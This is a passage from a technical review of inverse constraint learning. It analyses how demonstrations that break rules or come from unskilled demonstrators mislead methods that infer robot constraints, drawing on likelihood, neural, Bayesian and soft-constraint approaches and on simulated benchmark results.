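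Some apparent violations come from the way researchers process the data. Stocking and colleagues study a pendulum whose angle and speed vary continuously. They divide the combinations of angle and speed into 100 cells, treat each cell as a candidate constraint, and check which cells each recorded path passes through. In their tests, the true constraint fills exactly one cell. If it filled only half of one, a demonstrator could pass through the other half without violating it, and the method would still rule out the whole cell.

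One intended use is to find the joint limits of people with back pain from recordings of their movements. If a patient bends further than usual even once, perhaps to pick up a dropped pen, the inference could rule out a real limit.

### How much of the rule disappears

The damage from a violation depends on how the researcher defines the candidate constraints. Suppose the forbidden patch covers nine squares and a demonstrator steps on one of them. If each square is a separate candidate, the method misses that square but can still find the other eight. If the only candidate is the whole patch, for example because the constraints are defined by features such as "wet floor", the method misses all nine.

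For a rule with a numerical threshold, the worst violation sets the inferred threshold. One version of Zhang and colleagues' method, for constraints of a known form, requires the learned constraint to hold at every demonstrated step. In one of their tests, a simulated running robot must not go further back than −3 on its track, and the method inferred a limit of −2.98 from one recording without violations. Had the recording included a single step at −4, the inferred limit would have had to be −4 or lower, even if the robot had turned back at −3 every other time. Similarly, the fastest driver in a dataset would set the inferred speed limit.

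Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, consider this kind of requirement too restrictive for noisy demonstrations. They study the related problem of inferring the demonstrator's objective when the constraints are known. They replace the strict conditions with penalty functions, which outperformed older ways of relaxing the conditions in three simulated systems.

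*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the likelihood to worlds where actions have uncertain outcomes. It gives each dangerous state a tolerance ψ, the highest acceptable probability of entering that state on the next step. Only the risk of the chosen action counts, so a demonstrator who takes a sensible action but enters a dangerous state by bad luck does not weaken the constraint.

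A demonstrator who takes a reckless step weakens the constraint, because the method sets ψ, the risk the constraint allows, at least as high as the riskiest choice in any demonstration. In McPherson and colleagues' test world, a walker moves across a grid in eight directions, but on 10% of steps goes in one of the other seven directions at random. Passing next to a forbidden square carries a 1.4% risk of slipping onto it, while stepping straight towards it carries a 90% risk. If nobody heads for the square, ψ can stay at 1.4%. If one walker in 100 steps straight towards it once, ψ has to rise to 90%. No action on this grid is riskier than that, so the constraint no longer forbids anything.

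### Violations in the integer program

Chou and colleagues' integer program marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe. It allows for imperfect demonstrators through a bound δ and a probability p, but these apply only to paths that score better on the objective and that nobody took. They help when a demonstrator lacks skill, but when a demonstrator breaks a rule, the program still marks the forbidden cells on the path as safe.

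A single violation can also make the program miss a real constraint and infer a spurious one. Suppose the direct path between two doors crosses two cells, A and B, whose status the program doesn't know. A is forbidden and B is free. One person takes a detour, so the program requires at least one of the two cells to be unsafe. Later, someone walks over A on the way to a different door. The program now has to mark A as safe, which leaves B as the only possible reason for the detour, so B becomes "guaranteed unsafe".

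If A had been the only unknown cell on the direct path, the conditions would have contradicted each other. This would also happen on Chou and colleagues' 5×5 grid if a fifth person stepped on any of the six cells that are unsafe in all three remaining maps.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, whereas the likelihood method just returns a smaller set of constraints. But the contradiction does not show which demonstration is at fault. The person who took the detour may have been able to go straight across, or the person who went straight across may have broken a rule. Deleting the direct path from the list of unsafe paths would remove the contradiction, but it assumes that the detour was unnecessary. If the crossing was a violation, the deletion would discard correct evidence of a real rule.

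### Why neural networks loosen the rule gradually

In the neural method of Anwar and colleagues, the feasibility function φ replaces the yes-or-no test in the likelihood:

P(ξ | φ) = exp(βR(ξ)) φ(ξ) / Z(φ)

The network's output can approach zero but never reach it, so a demonstration that violates the rule lowers the rule's likelihood, but not to zero. The network therefore learns an intermediate value, which we can calculate exactly for the two routes.

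Let f be the value of φ for the short route, and let φ be 1 for the long route. A share v of the demonstrations take the short route and thereby break the rule. Leaving out terms that do not depend on f, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration is

v log f − log(f e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²)

Its derivative with respect to f is

(v − p)/f, where p = f e⁻¹⁰ / (f e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²)

Here p is the probability that the learner's own policy takes the short route. When the demonstrators take it more often than the learner, the derivative is positive and training raises f. When they take it less often, training lowers f. Training therefore stops when p = v, the point at which the learner breaks the rule exactly as often as the demonstrators do. Solving for f gives

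f = e⁻² × v/(1 − v)

| Share of demonstrations that break the rule | Fitted φ for the short route | Equivalent penalty on the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.6 |

When 2% of trips use the short route, the rule is almost intact, although the exact likelihood would very probably have erased it with 100 demonstrations. As that share rises, φ climbs steadily and reaches 1 at 88%, the share the model predicts for people who are free to choose.

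The last column shows that the remaining rule is only a finite penalty. Multiplying exp(βR) by φ has the same effect as subtracting −log(φ)/β from the reward, so any φ above zero acts as a penalty for taking the short route. A penalty deters people only while it exceeds the benefit. Suppose the network learned φ from demonstrators who broke the rule on 20% of trips, when the short route saved 2 units. If the saving later grows to 5 units and φ stays the same, the model predicts that the learner will take the short route on 83% of trips. Even if the demonstrators broke the rule on only 2% of trips, the learner will take it on 29%. A learner that had inferred the hard constraint would still never take it.

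φ also depends on how tempting the violation was, because the formula divides the odds that a demonstrator breaks the rule by the odds that someone would take the same route if it were allowed. If the short route had saved 5 units during the demonstrations, a 20% violation rate would have given a φ of 0.002 instead of 0.03. This is reasonable, since resisting a large temptation 80% of the time is stronger evidence of a rule than resisting a small one equally often. But it means one cannot calculate the violation rate from φ without knowing the reward and β.

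Other neural methods aim for a similar match. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* trains the constraint as a classifier that separates the states a policy visits from those the expert visits. The log ratio that Qadri and colleagues derived for such a classifier is infinite only if the expert never takes the forbidden route. If an unconstrained policy takes that route 88% of the time and 2% of demonstrations do, the log ratio in the first round is 3.8. If 20% of demonstrations do, it falls to 1.5.

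Some definitions of safety can count violations as safe. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues define φ as the probability that an action is safe, where "safe" means within the support of the expert's distribution, the set of things the expert does with probability above zero. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also equates safe actions with those in the expert's distribution. Read literally, these definitions make any action an expert sometimes performs safe, even if the expert knows it is forbidden.

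### What the two-route calculation leaves out

Real training differs from this calculation in several ways, some of which loosen the rule further. When some demonstrations contain violations, Anwar and colleagues' penalty that pushes φ towards 1 loosens the real constraint as well as the spurious ones.

The budget can have a much larger effect. Anwar and colleagues train the policy by requiring the average of 1 − φ over its trajectories to stay below a small budget, rather than by weighting each route by φ. With a budget of 0.01, the policy can take the short route on at most a fraction 0.01/(1 − f) of its trips. To match demonstrators who take it 20% of the time, f has to rise to 0.95 rather than 0.03.

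The budget also limits how often the policy takes the short route, so a larger saving would not raise the share above 20%. If fewer than 1% of demonstrations break the rule, φ stays near zero, because the policy already takes the short route more often than the demonstrators do. A budget therefore preserves the rule when violations are rarer than the budget allows, but choosing it well requires an estimate of how common violations are.

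Many applications need a yes-or-no answer, so they compare φ with a threshold. If the whole route had a single score, inference in the two-route example with a threshold of 0.5 would recover the full rule as long as fewer than 79% of demonstrations broke it. In practice φ scores each step, and the likelihood depends only on the product of these scores. If the short route has ten steps with equal scores, a product of 0.003 corresponds to about 0.55 per step. Every step then counts as permitted, although only 2% of the demonstrators broke the rule. With ten such steps, the constraint disappears once violations exceed 0.7%.

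A neural network also generalizes across similar states. If one person cuts across the corner of the wet patch, training may raise φ for the rest of the patch, and perhaps for wet floors in other rooms. Conversely, if many people walk around other wet patches, training may keep φ low at the corner. The two-route example has no neighbouring states, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

Finally, training may stop before the learner matches the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues' neural method, which does not aim for a match, averages its penalty for predicted violations over all the demonstrated steps, while a second term marks higher-reward alternatives as unsafe. One forbidden step would have very little weight in a dataset of 50,000 steps, like those in their robot experiments, but a violation that many demonstrators repeat would have much more.

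### Removing the violators first

Removing every violating demonstration before inference would solve all these problems. This is easy in simulation, where researchers can set the constraints. Liu and colleagues train the demonstrators in their benchmark under constraints they chose themselves, so they can check each run for violations and either leave out the violating runs or include them on purpose. They cannot do the same with recordings of real drivers, because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obey, and checking the recordings for violations would require already knowing the constraint to be inferred.

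Scobee and Sastry make a similar assumption in an appendix on environments with random outcomes. They assume the demonstrations are consistent with the constraints because someone selected them for that purpose. That person must have been able to recognise a violation.

An algorithm without this knowledge could try to discard the demonstrations that fit its model worst. In the example with 99 obedient trips and one violation, the result depends on the algorithm's starting assumption. If it assumes no constraint, the short route has a probability of 88% and the long route 12%, so the 99 obedient trips fit worst and the algorithm discards them. If it assumes that the short route is closed, the violation has a probability of zero, and the algorithm discards the violation. In both cases the remaining data confirm the starting assumption.

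Discarding the rarest behaviour would give the right answer here, but only because most people obeyed the rule. On a road where 80% of drivers speed, it would remove the drivers who obey the limit. Discarding rare behaviour also removes people who do something unusual but allowed. Suppose 98 people take the long route and two take the short one. Those two may have broken a rule that closes the short route, or the short route may include a ladder that only they can climb. The recordings would be identical in both cases, and if the ladder is the explanation, removing the two climbers would lead the learner to infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

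Demonstrators can be sorted into groups without deciding in advance which of them obey the real constraint. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method by Qiao and colleagues (2023) that estimates which states and actions are typical of each type of demonstrator, assigns each trajectory to the type it fits best, and infers a separate constraint for each type. This might separate speeding drivers from lawful ones without knowing the speed limit, but it would return two limits without indicating which one is the law. It also assigns whole trajectories, so a driver who speeds for ten seconds on an hour-long trip would probably be placed in the lawful group and loosen the limit inferred for it.

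Some signals show that a demonstrator broke a rule without showing which rule. In the constrained version of Anwar and colleagues' simulated worlds, an episode ends as soon as the agent breaks a constraint, so a recording that stops early may contain a violation. On a real road, a crash, a fine or an objection from a driving instructor could also indicate a violation. But most people who speed arrive safely and without a fine, so their recordings end the same way as those of lawful drivers.

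## Theory: statistical models that tolerate errors

Removing violating demonstrations before inference works only if someone can recognise a violation. The alternative is to keep every demonstration and model the demonstrator as fallible. But a model that allows for broken rules may not allow for lack of skill.

### A model that expects violations

The simplest model of this kind assumes that two processes generate the demonstrations. With probability η, an error process generates the demonstration and the demonstrator breaks the rule. Otherwise, the demonstrator obeys the rule and chooses among the permitted routes as usual. Statisticians call this a contamination model, and η is the contamination rate.

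Take the two routes from the previous section, with costs of 10 and 12 and β = 1. Of 100 demonstrations, 98 follow the long route and two follow the short one, and the researcher sets η to 0.02. If a rule closes the short route, each long trip has a probability of 0.98 and each short trip 0.02. The log-likelihood of the record is then

98 ln 0.98 + 2 ln 0.02 ≈ −9.8

Without a rule, people are free to choose, and the maximum-entropy model expects most of them to take the short route:

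98 ln 0.1192 + 2 ln 0.8808 ≈ −208.7

The record is about 10⁸⁶ times more probable with the rule than without it. Under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, a single violation would have made the rule impossible. In this model, each short trip, which violates the rule, divides the odds of the rule by 44, and each long trip multiplies them by 8.2, so two violations have little effect.

The choice of η determines how much disobedience it takes to reject the rule. The last column of this table assumes a long record and equal prior probabilities for the two explanations.

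| Contamination rate η | Factor by which one short trip lowers the odds of the rule | Share of short trips needed to overturn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | any |
| 0.1% | 881 | 24% |
| 2% | 44 | 36% |
| 10% | 8.8 | 48% |

A model can still favor the rule when violations are much more common than η predicts. With η at 2%, a record with 30% short trips fits the rule badly, but it fits free choice even worse, because demonstrators who were free to choose would take the short route on 88% of trips.

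If η is estimated from the data, almost any record supports a rule. The best estimate of η is the share of short trips, and with that value the model with a rule always fits at least as well as the model without one. If 80 of 100 people take the short route, the log-likelihood is −50.0 for a rule that 80% of people break and −52.7 for no rule. The researcher therefore has to limit η in advance, and that limit is an assumption about the demonstrators.

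### The same record without a rule

The ladder from the earlier sections could produce the same record. If no rule exists but the demonstrators manage to climb the ladder on only 2% of trips, the log-likelihood is

98 ln 0.98 + 2 ln 0.02 ≈ −9.8

This expression is identical to the previous one, so more recordings of the same people on the same routes would not show which explanation is correct. But a robot that climbs well should take the short route if people avoid it because of the ladder, and never take it if they avoid it because of a rule.

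With η = 0, the two successful climbs would have ruled out the constraint. The contamination model instead treats them as violations of it. Tolerating violations therefore makes a spurious constraint easier to infer and harder to correct.

In the earlier example, ten trips by someone who cannot climb raised the odds of a rule to more than a million to one. An η of 2% barely changes those odds, but a good climber must then make four trips over the ladder, rather than one, before the rule becomes less likely than not. At η = 10%, it takes seven trips.

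Tolerating lack of skill has the opposite drawback, since a generous suboptimality bound δ makes the inference miss real constraints. The trade-off arises because constraint inference has only two kinds of evidence. When a demonstrator avoids a better route, this is evidence for a rule against taking it, but the evidence is weaker if lack of skill could also explain the choice. Taking the route is evidence that no such rule exists, unless the demonstrator may have been violating it, in which case this evidence is weaker too. A researcher who allows generously for both lack of skill and violations will therefore learn very little from the demonstrations.

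### Soft constraints and what the budget permits

Soft-constraint learning tolerates violations without treating any demonstration as an error, because the rule limits only the average cost. Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget d in advance, then alternate between two steps.

In the first step, the algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost within d, and adds it to a collection Π. In the second, it revises the cost function c by solving

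maximise over c the lowest cost of any policy in Π, subject to the demonstrators' average cost ≤ d

A policy that earns more reward than the demonstrators thus exceeds the budget, and the algorithm has to find another in the next round. A step that violates a constraint in a single demonstration can still count against the budget, because only the demonstrators' average has to stay within it.

The second step is hard to compute, so in practice Gaurav and colleagues replace the cheapest policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies found so far. This loses the guarantee of convergence, although the algorithm still converged in their experiments. They minimise

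−(cost of the mixture) + λ max(0, demonstrators' average cost − d)

The second term applies only when the demonstrators exceed the budget. A separate network estimates how common each step is among the demonstrators, and the mixture gives more weight to trajectories that the network classifies as unlike the demonstrations. If only a few demonstrators take a forbidden route, the network will probably still classify that route as unlike the demonstrations, and the algorithm will keep raising its cost. The algorithm does not do this for a violation that is common among the demonstrators.

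In the two-route example, the budget lets the learner break the rule by taking the short route as often as the demonstrators did, but no more often. Suppose each short trip has a cost of x, each long trip has a cost of zero, and a share v of the demonstrations take the short route. The demonstrators' average cost is then vx. The algorithm raises x until this average reaches the budget d, so x = d/v. A learner that takes the short route on a share w of its trips has an average cost of wd/v, which is within the budget as long as w is no larger than v.

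The budget d cancels out of this result. Gaurav and colleagues justify fixing d in the same way, since multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. Choosing d carefully therefore doesn't protect against violations, because they affect the learned cost. Violations also mislead the inference if the researcher already knows the cost and sets d to the demonstrators' average, since every violation raises that average.

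The learner also has a reason to use its whole allowance of violations, because it maximizes reward. If the demonstrators accidentally broke the rule on 2% of trips, the learner will break it on 2% of trips whenever doing so increases its reward. It may also break the rule in worse places, because the allowance limits only the total. Even if the demonstrators slipped in empty rooms, the learner will break the rule wherever a shortcut saves the most time.

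A cap on the cost of each step can increase the allowance further. In Gaurav and colleagues' network, the cap is 1, so if the short route has ten forbidden steps, a trip along it costs at most 10 (ignoring discounting). With a budget of 0.99, the value in their main grid experiments, the learner could take the short route on 9.9% of trips even if only 2% of demonstrators did.

This allowance is correct in some settings, for example if 2% of careful walkers slip on ice and slide onto a forbidden patch. Liu and colleagues, in their survey, justify soft constraints as an allowance for such accidents. But if 2% of walkers cut across the patch to save time, the true rule may still be a hard constraint, even though the learned budget permits the shortcut.

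Soft constraints do not protect against a demonstrator's lack of skill. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given poor demonstrators, their method would infer constraints that make the poor demonstrations optimal. They offer this as a hypothesis, but their convergence proof supports it.

The proof supposes, for contradiction, that the algorithm stops at a policy other than the demonstrators' own. The demonstrators' behaviour was within the budget in every round, so each policy in the collection earns at least as much reward as theirs. The proof also assumes that no other policy earns exactly the same reward, so each earns more. If the cost of every step is proportional to its reward, scaled so that the demonstrators' total cost is d, then every policy in the collection exceeds the budget. The algorithm could therefore have ruled them all out, so it would not have stopped.

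The argument also requires nonnegative rewards and a finite number of policies, but it does not require the demonstrators to be good. The cost function it relies on in effect forbids earning more reward than the demonstrators did.

### Random worlds are a different problem

Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on a seven-by-seven grid where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction. The mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.08 without slipping, and 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08 with slip probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. The researchers attribute the improvement at low slip rates to the agents visiting a wider range of states. But the learned policy resembled the demonstrators less as slipping increased. A measure of the difference between where the policy and the demonstrators went rose from 0.36 without slipping to 0.45, 1.13 and 1.29 at the three slip probabilities.

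This experiment tests robustness to errors caused by the environment. The demonstrators were programs trained under the true constraint, and the floor made them slip. The experiment does not test what happens when demonstrators choose to break a rule or cannot follow a permitted route.

Papers often use "robust" for this other property, or for constraints that still work when the environment's dynamics change, for example when a real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. A planner can prepare for such changes by keeping a wider margin from the learned boundary. But if the boundary is spurious, the margin only enlarges the area that the robot avoids unnecessarily, and if violations have erased a real boundary, the planner can't apply a margin to it.

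The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. A demonstrator's consistent mistakes belong to neither category, because they would persist even in a perfectly predictable environment with unlimited data.

### What a stated confidence covers

Bayesian methods address epistemic uncertainty by returning a probability for each candidate constraint instead of a single best guess. These probabilities depend on which explanations the researcher includes.

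Suppose a researcher has the record with 98 long trips and two short ones, and compares only a rule that people break 2% of the time with free choice by capable people. The researcher will become practically certain of the rule. But if the ladder is included as a third explanation, with the same starting probabilities as in the earlier example (0.1% for the rule and 1% for inability), the probability of the rule stays at about 9%.

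Liu and colleagues describe a Bayesian method by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) that works with sets of forbidden states. The algorithm draws many candidate sets, each with a penalty for entering the forbidden states, and scores each candidate by how probable it makes the demonstrations. The result is a probability that each state is forbidden. If the penalty is finite, a forbidden step is improbable but not impossible, so one violation need not erase a constraint. But every candidate is a set of forbidden states, and none of them represents a demonstrator who cannot climb. The survey presents the method as a remedy for limited data and notes that researchers have validated it mainly on discrete states. (A preference-based version also uses rankings of the demonstrations.)

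Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose a confidence level, and their algorithm aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. They interpret the feasibility φ of a trajectory as the share of people who would judge it safe, and describe their uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. At 90% confidence, the algorithm uses the value that the true share has a 90% probability of exceeding.

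A neural network sets the shape of the distribution. It compares the trajectory with every demonstration and turns each comparison into fractional votes for "feasible" and "infeasible". In a simplified case where the prior is uniform and every similar demonstration adds one full vote for "feasible", the 90% value is 0.68 after five votes and 0.96 after 50. The constraint is therefore strict when data are scarce and relaxes as more arrive.

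The algorithm treats violations as evidence that the behavior is allowed. In the simplified version, 50 recordings of speeding would raise the feasibility of speeding to 0.96, the same value lawful driving would get from 50 recordings. The algorithm's confidence increases with the number of violators because its confidence level accounts only for the shortage of data. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are optimal and obey the constraint, and they list the reliance on infallible experts as a limitation.

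The main experiments used five simulated robots with random noise in their movements. The researchers trained the demonstrators under the true constraints and kept only the trajectories that did not violate them. At 70% confidence, the learned policies broke the true constraint on fewer than 30% of trajectories for four of the five robots. The exception was a cart balancing a pole, on which every method performed poorly.

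Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues present the 30% violation rate as what a confidence level of 70% should produce, but the confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is how often a policy breaks the true constraint. A policy trained to maximize reward will often go right up to the learned boundary, so a boundary that is slightly too loose could produce a violation on every trip.

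They also tested calibration (whether the predicted probabilities match reality) on 500 trajectories for each robot, half of them feasible. For four of the five robots, their method was better calibrated than VICRL, an earlier variational method that also uses Beta distributions. For the fifth, the two methods were about equal. None of these tests varied the quality of the demonstrators.

A user who suspects that the demonstrations contain violations could require a higher confidence level. In a test on a simulated walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the level from 30% to 90% reduced violations but also reduced reward. The higher level makes the constraint stricter everywhere, including in safe places. It cannot single out the places where demonstrators broke the rule, because the method treats the demonstrations there as evidence of safety.

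### Clumsy but obedient demonstrators

Some methods relax the assumption of good performance but keep the assumption of perfect obedience. One family starts from the KKT conditions, which Chou and colleagues used for locally optimal demonstrations. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, look for the constraint under which the demonstrations come closest to satisfying these conditions. Leaving out terms that keep the solution unique, they minimise

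‖∇cost + λ∇g‖² + ‖λg‖², subject to g ≤ 0 at every demonstrated state and λ ≥ 0

Here g again describes the constraint and λ its resistance. The first term is large if a small change that no boundary prevents would improve the path. The second is large if the explanation relies on a boundary that the path does not touch. Their sum is the residual, which is larger when the demonstrator is clumsy.

The method covers systems with linear dynamics and constraints with flat boundaries. The algorithm starts with a random boundary, finds the best λ for it, finds the best boundary for that λ, and repeats. Each step is an ordinary least-squares problem, which makes the method faster than the integer programs of Chou and colleagues. If the number of boundaries is unknown, the algorithm adds them one at a time until the residual stops falling noticeably.

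The condition g ≤ 0 stays strict, so every demonstrated state must be on the permitted side. If 99 walkers stop at a line three metres from the door and one continues to four metres, the boundary must be at least four metres from the door. A researcher could relax this condition as well by penalizing the squared gap between the boundary and each stopping point, which would put the boundary at the average, 3.01 metres. This estimate is nearly right if the walker who went further broke a rule. But if the floor is free up to four metres and the other 99 were timid, the strict version is right and the relaxed one infers a constraint that doesn't exist.

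Papadimitriou and Li tested their method with noise and with imperfect paths, repeating each simulation ten times. In a two-dimensional navigation task with two constraints, they added random errors to the recorded positions. With one demonstration, the algorithm sometimes misplaced one of the boundaries. With ten, it did better and recovered much more of the safe area than the 2020 method of Chou and colleagues. Both methods mistook about the same amount of unsafe area for safe area.

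For the imperfect paths, they planned optimal movements for a simulated robot arm using a simplified model of its physics, then recorded where the arm actually went. The residual was higher for these paths, but inference still worked with one demonstration and with ten. This is encouraging for small tracking errors, where the arm wobbles around the best path. But the experiment did not include consistent detours, such as a person avoiding half the room, which are very different.

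*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) similarly assumes that every demonstration obeys the constraint but may earn somewhat less than the best possible reward. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on examples known to belong to one class and unlabelled examples from both classes. Here the known examples are the demonstrated states, which are all feasible. The unlabelled examples come from a policy that earns more reward than the demonstrators and therefore presumably violates the constraint somewhere.

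Most states on such a trajectory may be harmless. Anwar and colleagues' method lowers the feasibility of all of them, including those the demonstrators also visit. Peng and Billard select only states further than a chosen distance from every demonstrated state, call these "reliable infeasible" data, and train the classifier to separate them from the demonstrations. They also keep the infeasible data from earlier rounds so that the classifier continues to label those states infeasible.

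This avoids marking demonstrated states as forbidden, but it cannot correct for violations. A forbidden step in a demonstration enters training with a firm label of "feasible", and the algorithm also leaves everything within the chosen distance of that step out of its first selection of infeasible data. In one of their tasks, where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, that distance was 3 centimetres. A single demonstration that passed through a cylinder would have kept everything within 3 centimetres of its path out of that first selection.

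The method's allowance for suboptimality has the opposite of its intended effect when rewards are negative. A trajectory with reward r counts as suspect only if (1 − δ)r ≥ the demonstration's reward. With positive rewards, this correctly requires a clear improvement over the demonstration. But the reward in the cylinder task was minus the length of the path, and multiplying a negative reward by 0.97 brings it closer to zero. With δ at 0.03, the formula as printed therefore admits paths up to about 3% longer than the demonstration, which makes it easier to infer spurious constraints.

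In that task, Peng and Billard used ten demonstrations from a program that knew the true constraint but followed a deliberately suboptimal, somewhat random policy. Averaged over 15 runs, the algorithm found 94.2% of the forbidden region, and the learned policy broke the constraint on only 0.47% of steps. But only 47.6% of the region it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. Poor demonstrations may not be the cause, because ten paths leave much of a three-dimensional space unvisited. Peng and Billard did not vary the demonstrator's skill, which would have separated the two effects, and they did not include demonstrations that violated the constraint.

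### Learning what is common

A one-class decision tree assumes that safe behaviour is whatever demonstrators commonly do. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes each demonstrated step by a list of features, such as speed and distance to the car in front. At each branch, the algorithm estimates how densely the steps are spread along every feature, picks the feature that divides them most cleanly, and cuts it into intervals around the peaks in density. The resulting tree represents the demonstrations as a set of boxes, and anything outside the boxes counts as a violation. People can read the tree as a list of rules.

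Because the boxes follow the peaks, a few unusual steps may fall outside them. Baert and colleagues state that the tree is naturally robust to a small number of bad examples, which they consider common in human demonstrations. They did not test this claim. It is plausible for rare violations far from normal behaviour, but a violation that many people repeat would form a peak and get its own box.

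The algorithm weakens this robustness by also adding outer limits for every feature, at the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations. If the tree never divides the data by speed, the only speed limit is the highest speed any driver reached.

Unlike most constraint inference, building the tree does not require knowing the reward, so the tree cannot distinguish places that people give up reward to avoid from places they have no reason to visit. Baert and colleagues deal with this afterwards by training a learner under the rules and deleting those it rarely breaks. This removes limits on behaviour that earns nothing, but it keeps a limit that comes from the demonstrators' lack of skill, because a capable learner would keep trying the better route and breaking the rule.

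Some of the rules that Baert and colleagues extracted from recordings of German motorway traffic illustrate the problem. One forbids speeds below 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 km/h, so slowing down for a traffic jam would violate it. Another pushes a car in the right-hand lane to move left under certain conditions. The team itself calls this rule debatable because it leads the car to prefer the left or middle lane.

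Baert and colleagues' simulated experiments also happened to indicate the effect of poor demonstrators. Two kinds of robot learned either to drive to a goal or to push a box to it, while avoiding hazards. The demonstrator programs were bad at pushing, even though they knew the true constraints. Baert and colleagues then applied the constraints learned from one task to the other.

| Robot driving to a goal | Source of the learned constraint | Reward | True constraint cost |
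|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | driving demonstrations | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point robot | pushing demonstrations | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car robot | driving demonstrations | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Car robot | pushing demonstrations | 0.3 | 14.4 |

With the constraints from pushing, the robots entered hazards less often but made little progress towards the goal. Baert and colleagues conclude that these constraints were too restrictive. Lack of skill probably contributed, but pushing a box also requires different movements from driving, so even expert pushers might have produced constraints too tight for driving.

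## Simulation experiments with flawed demonstrations

In a simulation, researchers set the true constraint, so they can compare it with the one an algorithm infers. They can also deliberately introduce flaws into the demonstrations, though few have done so. Liu and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this kind for their benchmark, which they posted in 2022 and published in 2023.

### Robots with a hidden limit

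The benchmark includes five simulated robots, each with a position limit that is not given to the learning algorithm. Three walking robots (the two-legged Half-Cheetah and Walker, and the four-legged Ant) may not go further back than −3 on their track. A swimming robot made of three linked segments may not go further forward than 0.5. A cart that balances a pole may not go further left than −0.015.

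Liu and colleagues placed each limit where the robot could earn more reward by crossing it. The walking robots are rewarded for the distance they cover and move backwards more easily than forwards, so the limit is behind them. The cart earns ten times as much per step at −0.01 or further left as it does on the right, but the limit leaves only a strip 0.005 wide where it can earn that reward. Programs that did not know the limits tended to break them. Otherwise, demonstrators who obeyed a limit would have looked the same as demonstrators who had no reason to cross it.

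The demonstrators were programs trained with the true limits. The researchers normally discarded any run that crossed a limit, but they did not guarantee that the remaining "clean" demonstrations were optimal. On some of the easier tasks, algorithms that had to infer the limit even outperformed the demonstrators.

Liu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which alternate between training a policy and revising a constraint:

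- GACL (generative adversarial constraint learning) trains a network ζ to give scores near 1 to steps that resemble the demonstrations and near 0 to other steps. It then adds log ζ to the reward, which penalises unfamiliar steps.
- BC2L (binary classifier constraint learning) also trains a classifier, but uses its output as a cost that the policy must keep within a budget.
- MECL (maximum entropy constraint learning) is the neural method of Anwar and colleagues, with its feasibility function φ.
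- VICRL (variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning), which Liu and colleagues introduced, estimates a probability distribution for φ instead of a single value.

For each action in each state, VICRL's network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over φ. Training maximises

expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations − divergence of the distribution from a prior

The second term discourages unnecessary constraints, as Anwar and colleagues' penalty does, and also controls the spread of the distribution. The policy then trains under values of φ drawn from the distribution. Where the data leave φ uncertain, some of these values impose strict constraints, which makes the policy cautious.

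The benchmark measures how often the final policy breaks the true limit during a run and how much reward it collects before doing so. With clean demonstrations, the policies broke the limit in these shares of test runs:

| Robot | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Cart with pole | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
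| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |

Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the inferred constraint. Liu and colleagues warn that policies trained with their method do not reliably obey even a correct constraint. An algorithm can also learn a good policy while inferring the wrong constraint. On seven-by-seven grids, most of the algorithms learned to behave much like the demonstrators, but usually inferred constraints that covered more squares than the true ones.

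### Demonstrators who act at random

Liu and colleagues produced violations by making the demonstrators take random actions during recording. They built datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one forbidden step. The main text gives the results for the Half-Cheetah, and an appendix gives training curves for the other four robots.

As the share of violating trajectories grew, the learned policies broke the limit more often and earned less reward before doing so. Performance declined most for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, but its performance fell sharply when 80% of the trajectories were violating, and its policies had broken the Half-Cheetah's limit in 40% of runs even with clean demonstrations.

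VICRL was safer than MECL on that robot when the demonstrations contained no violations, but it was not the most robust method when they did. This fits the theory, because a distribution over φ accounts for limited data but not for violations.

Liu and colleagues do not explain why MECL did best, but the difference in training rules may be the reason. BC2L uses a classifier that, if ideal, scores each state by the share of visits that come from demonstrators. If every run of the policy crosses the limit and 20% of the demonstrations do, the score beyond the limit is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. If 80% of the demonstrations cross it, the score rises to 0.44. MECL instead keeps lowering φ beyond the limit for as long as the policy crosses it more often than the demonstrators do. This can bring the policy's crossing rate down from 100% to 20% in the first case, but only to 80% in the second. Real training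 won't match these figures exactly, because the policy changes along with the constraint.

GACL has a different weakness. Its penalty grows without bound as ζ approaches zero, but falls to 1.6 per step if violations raise ζ to 0.2. The robot will then keep moving backwards if doing so earns it more than 1.6 per step.

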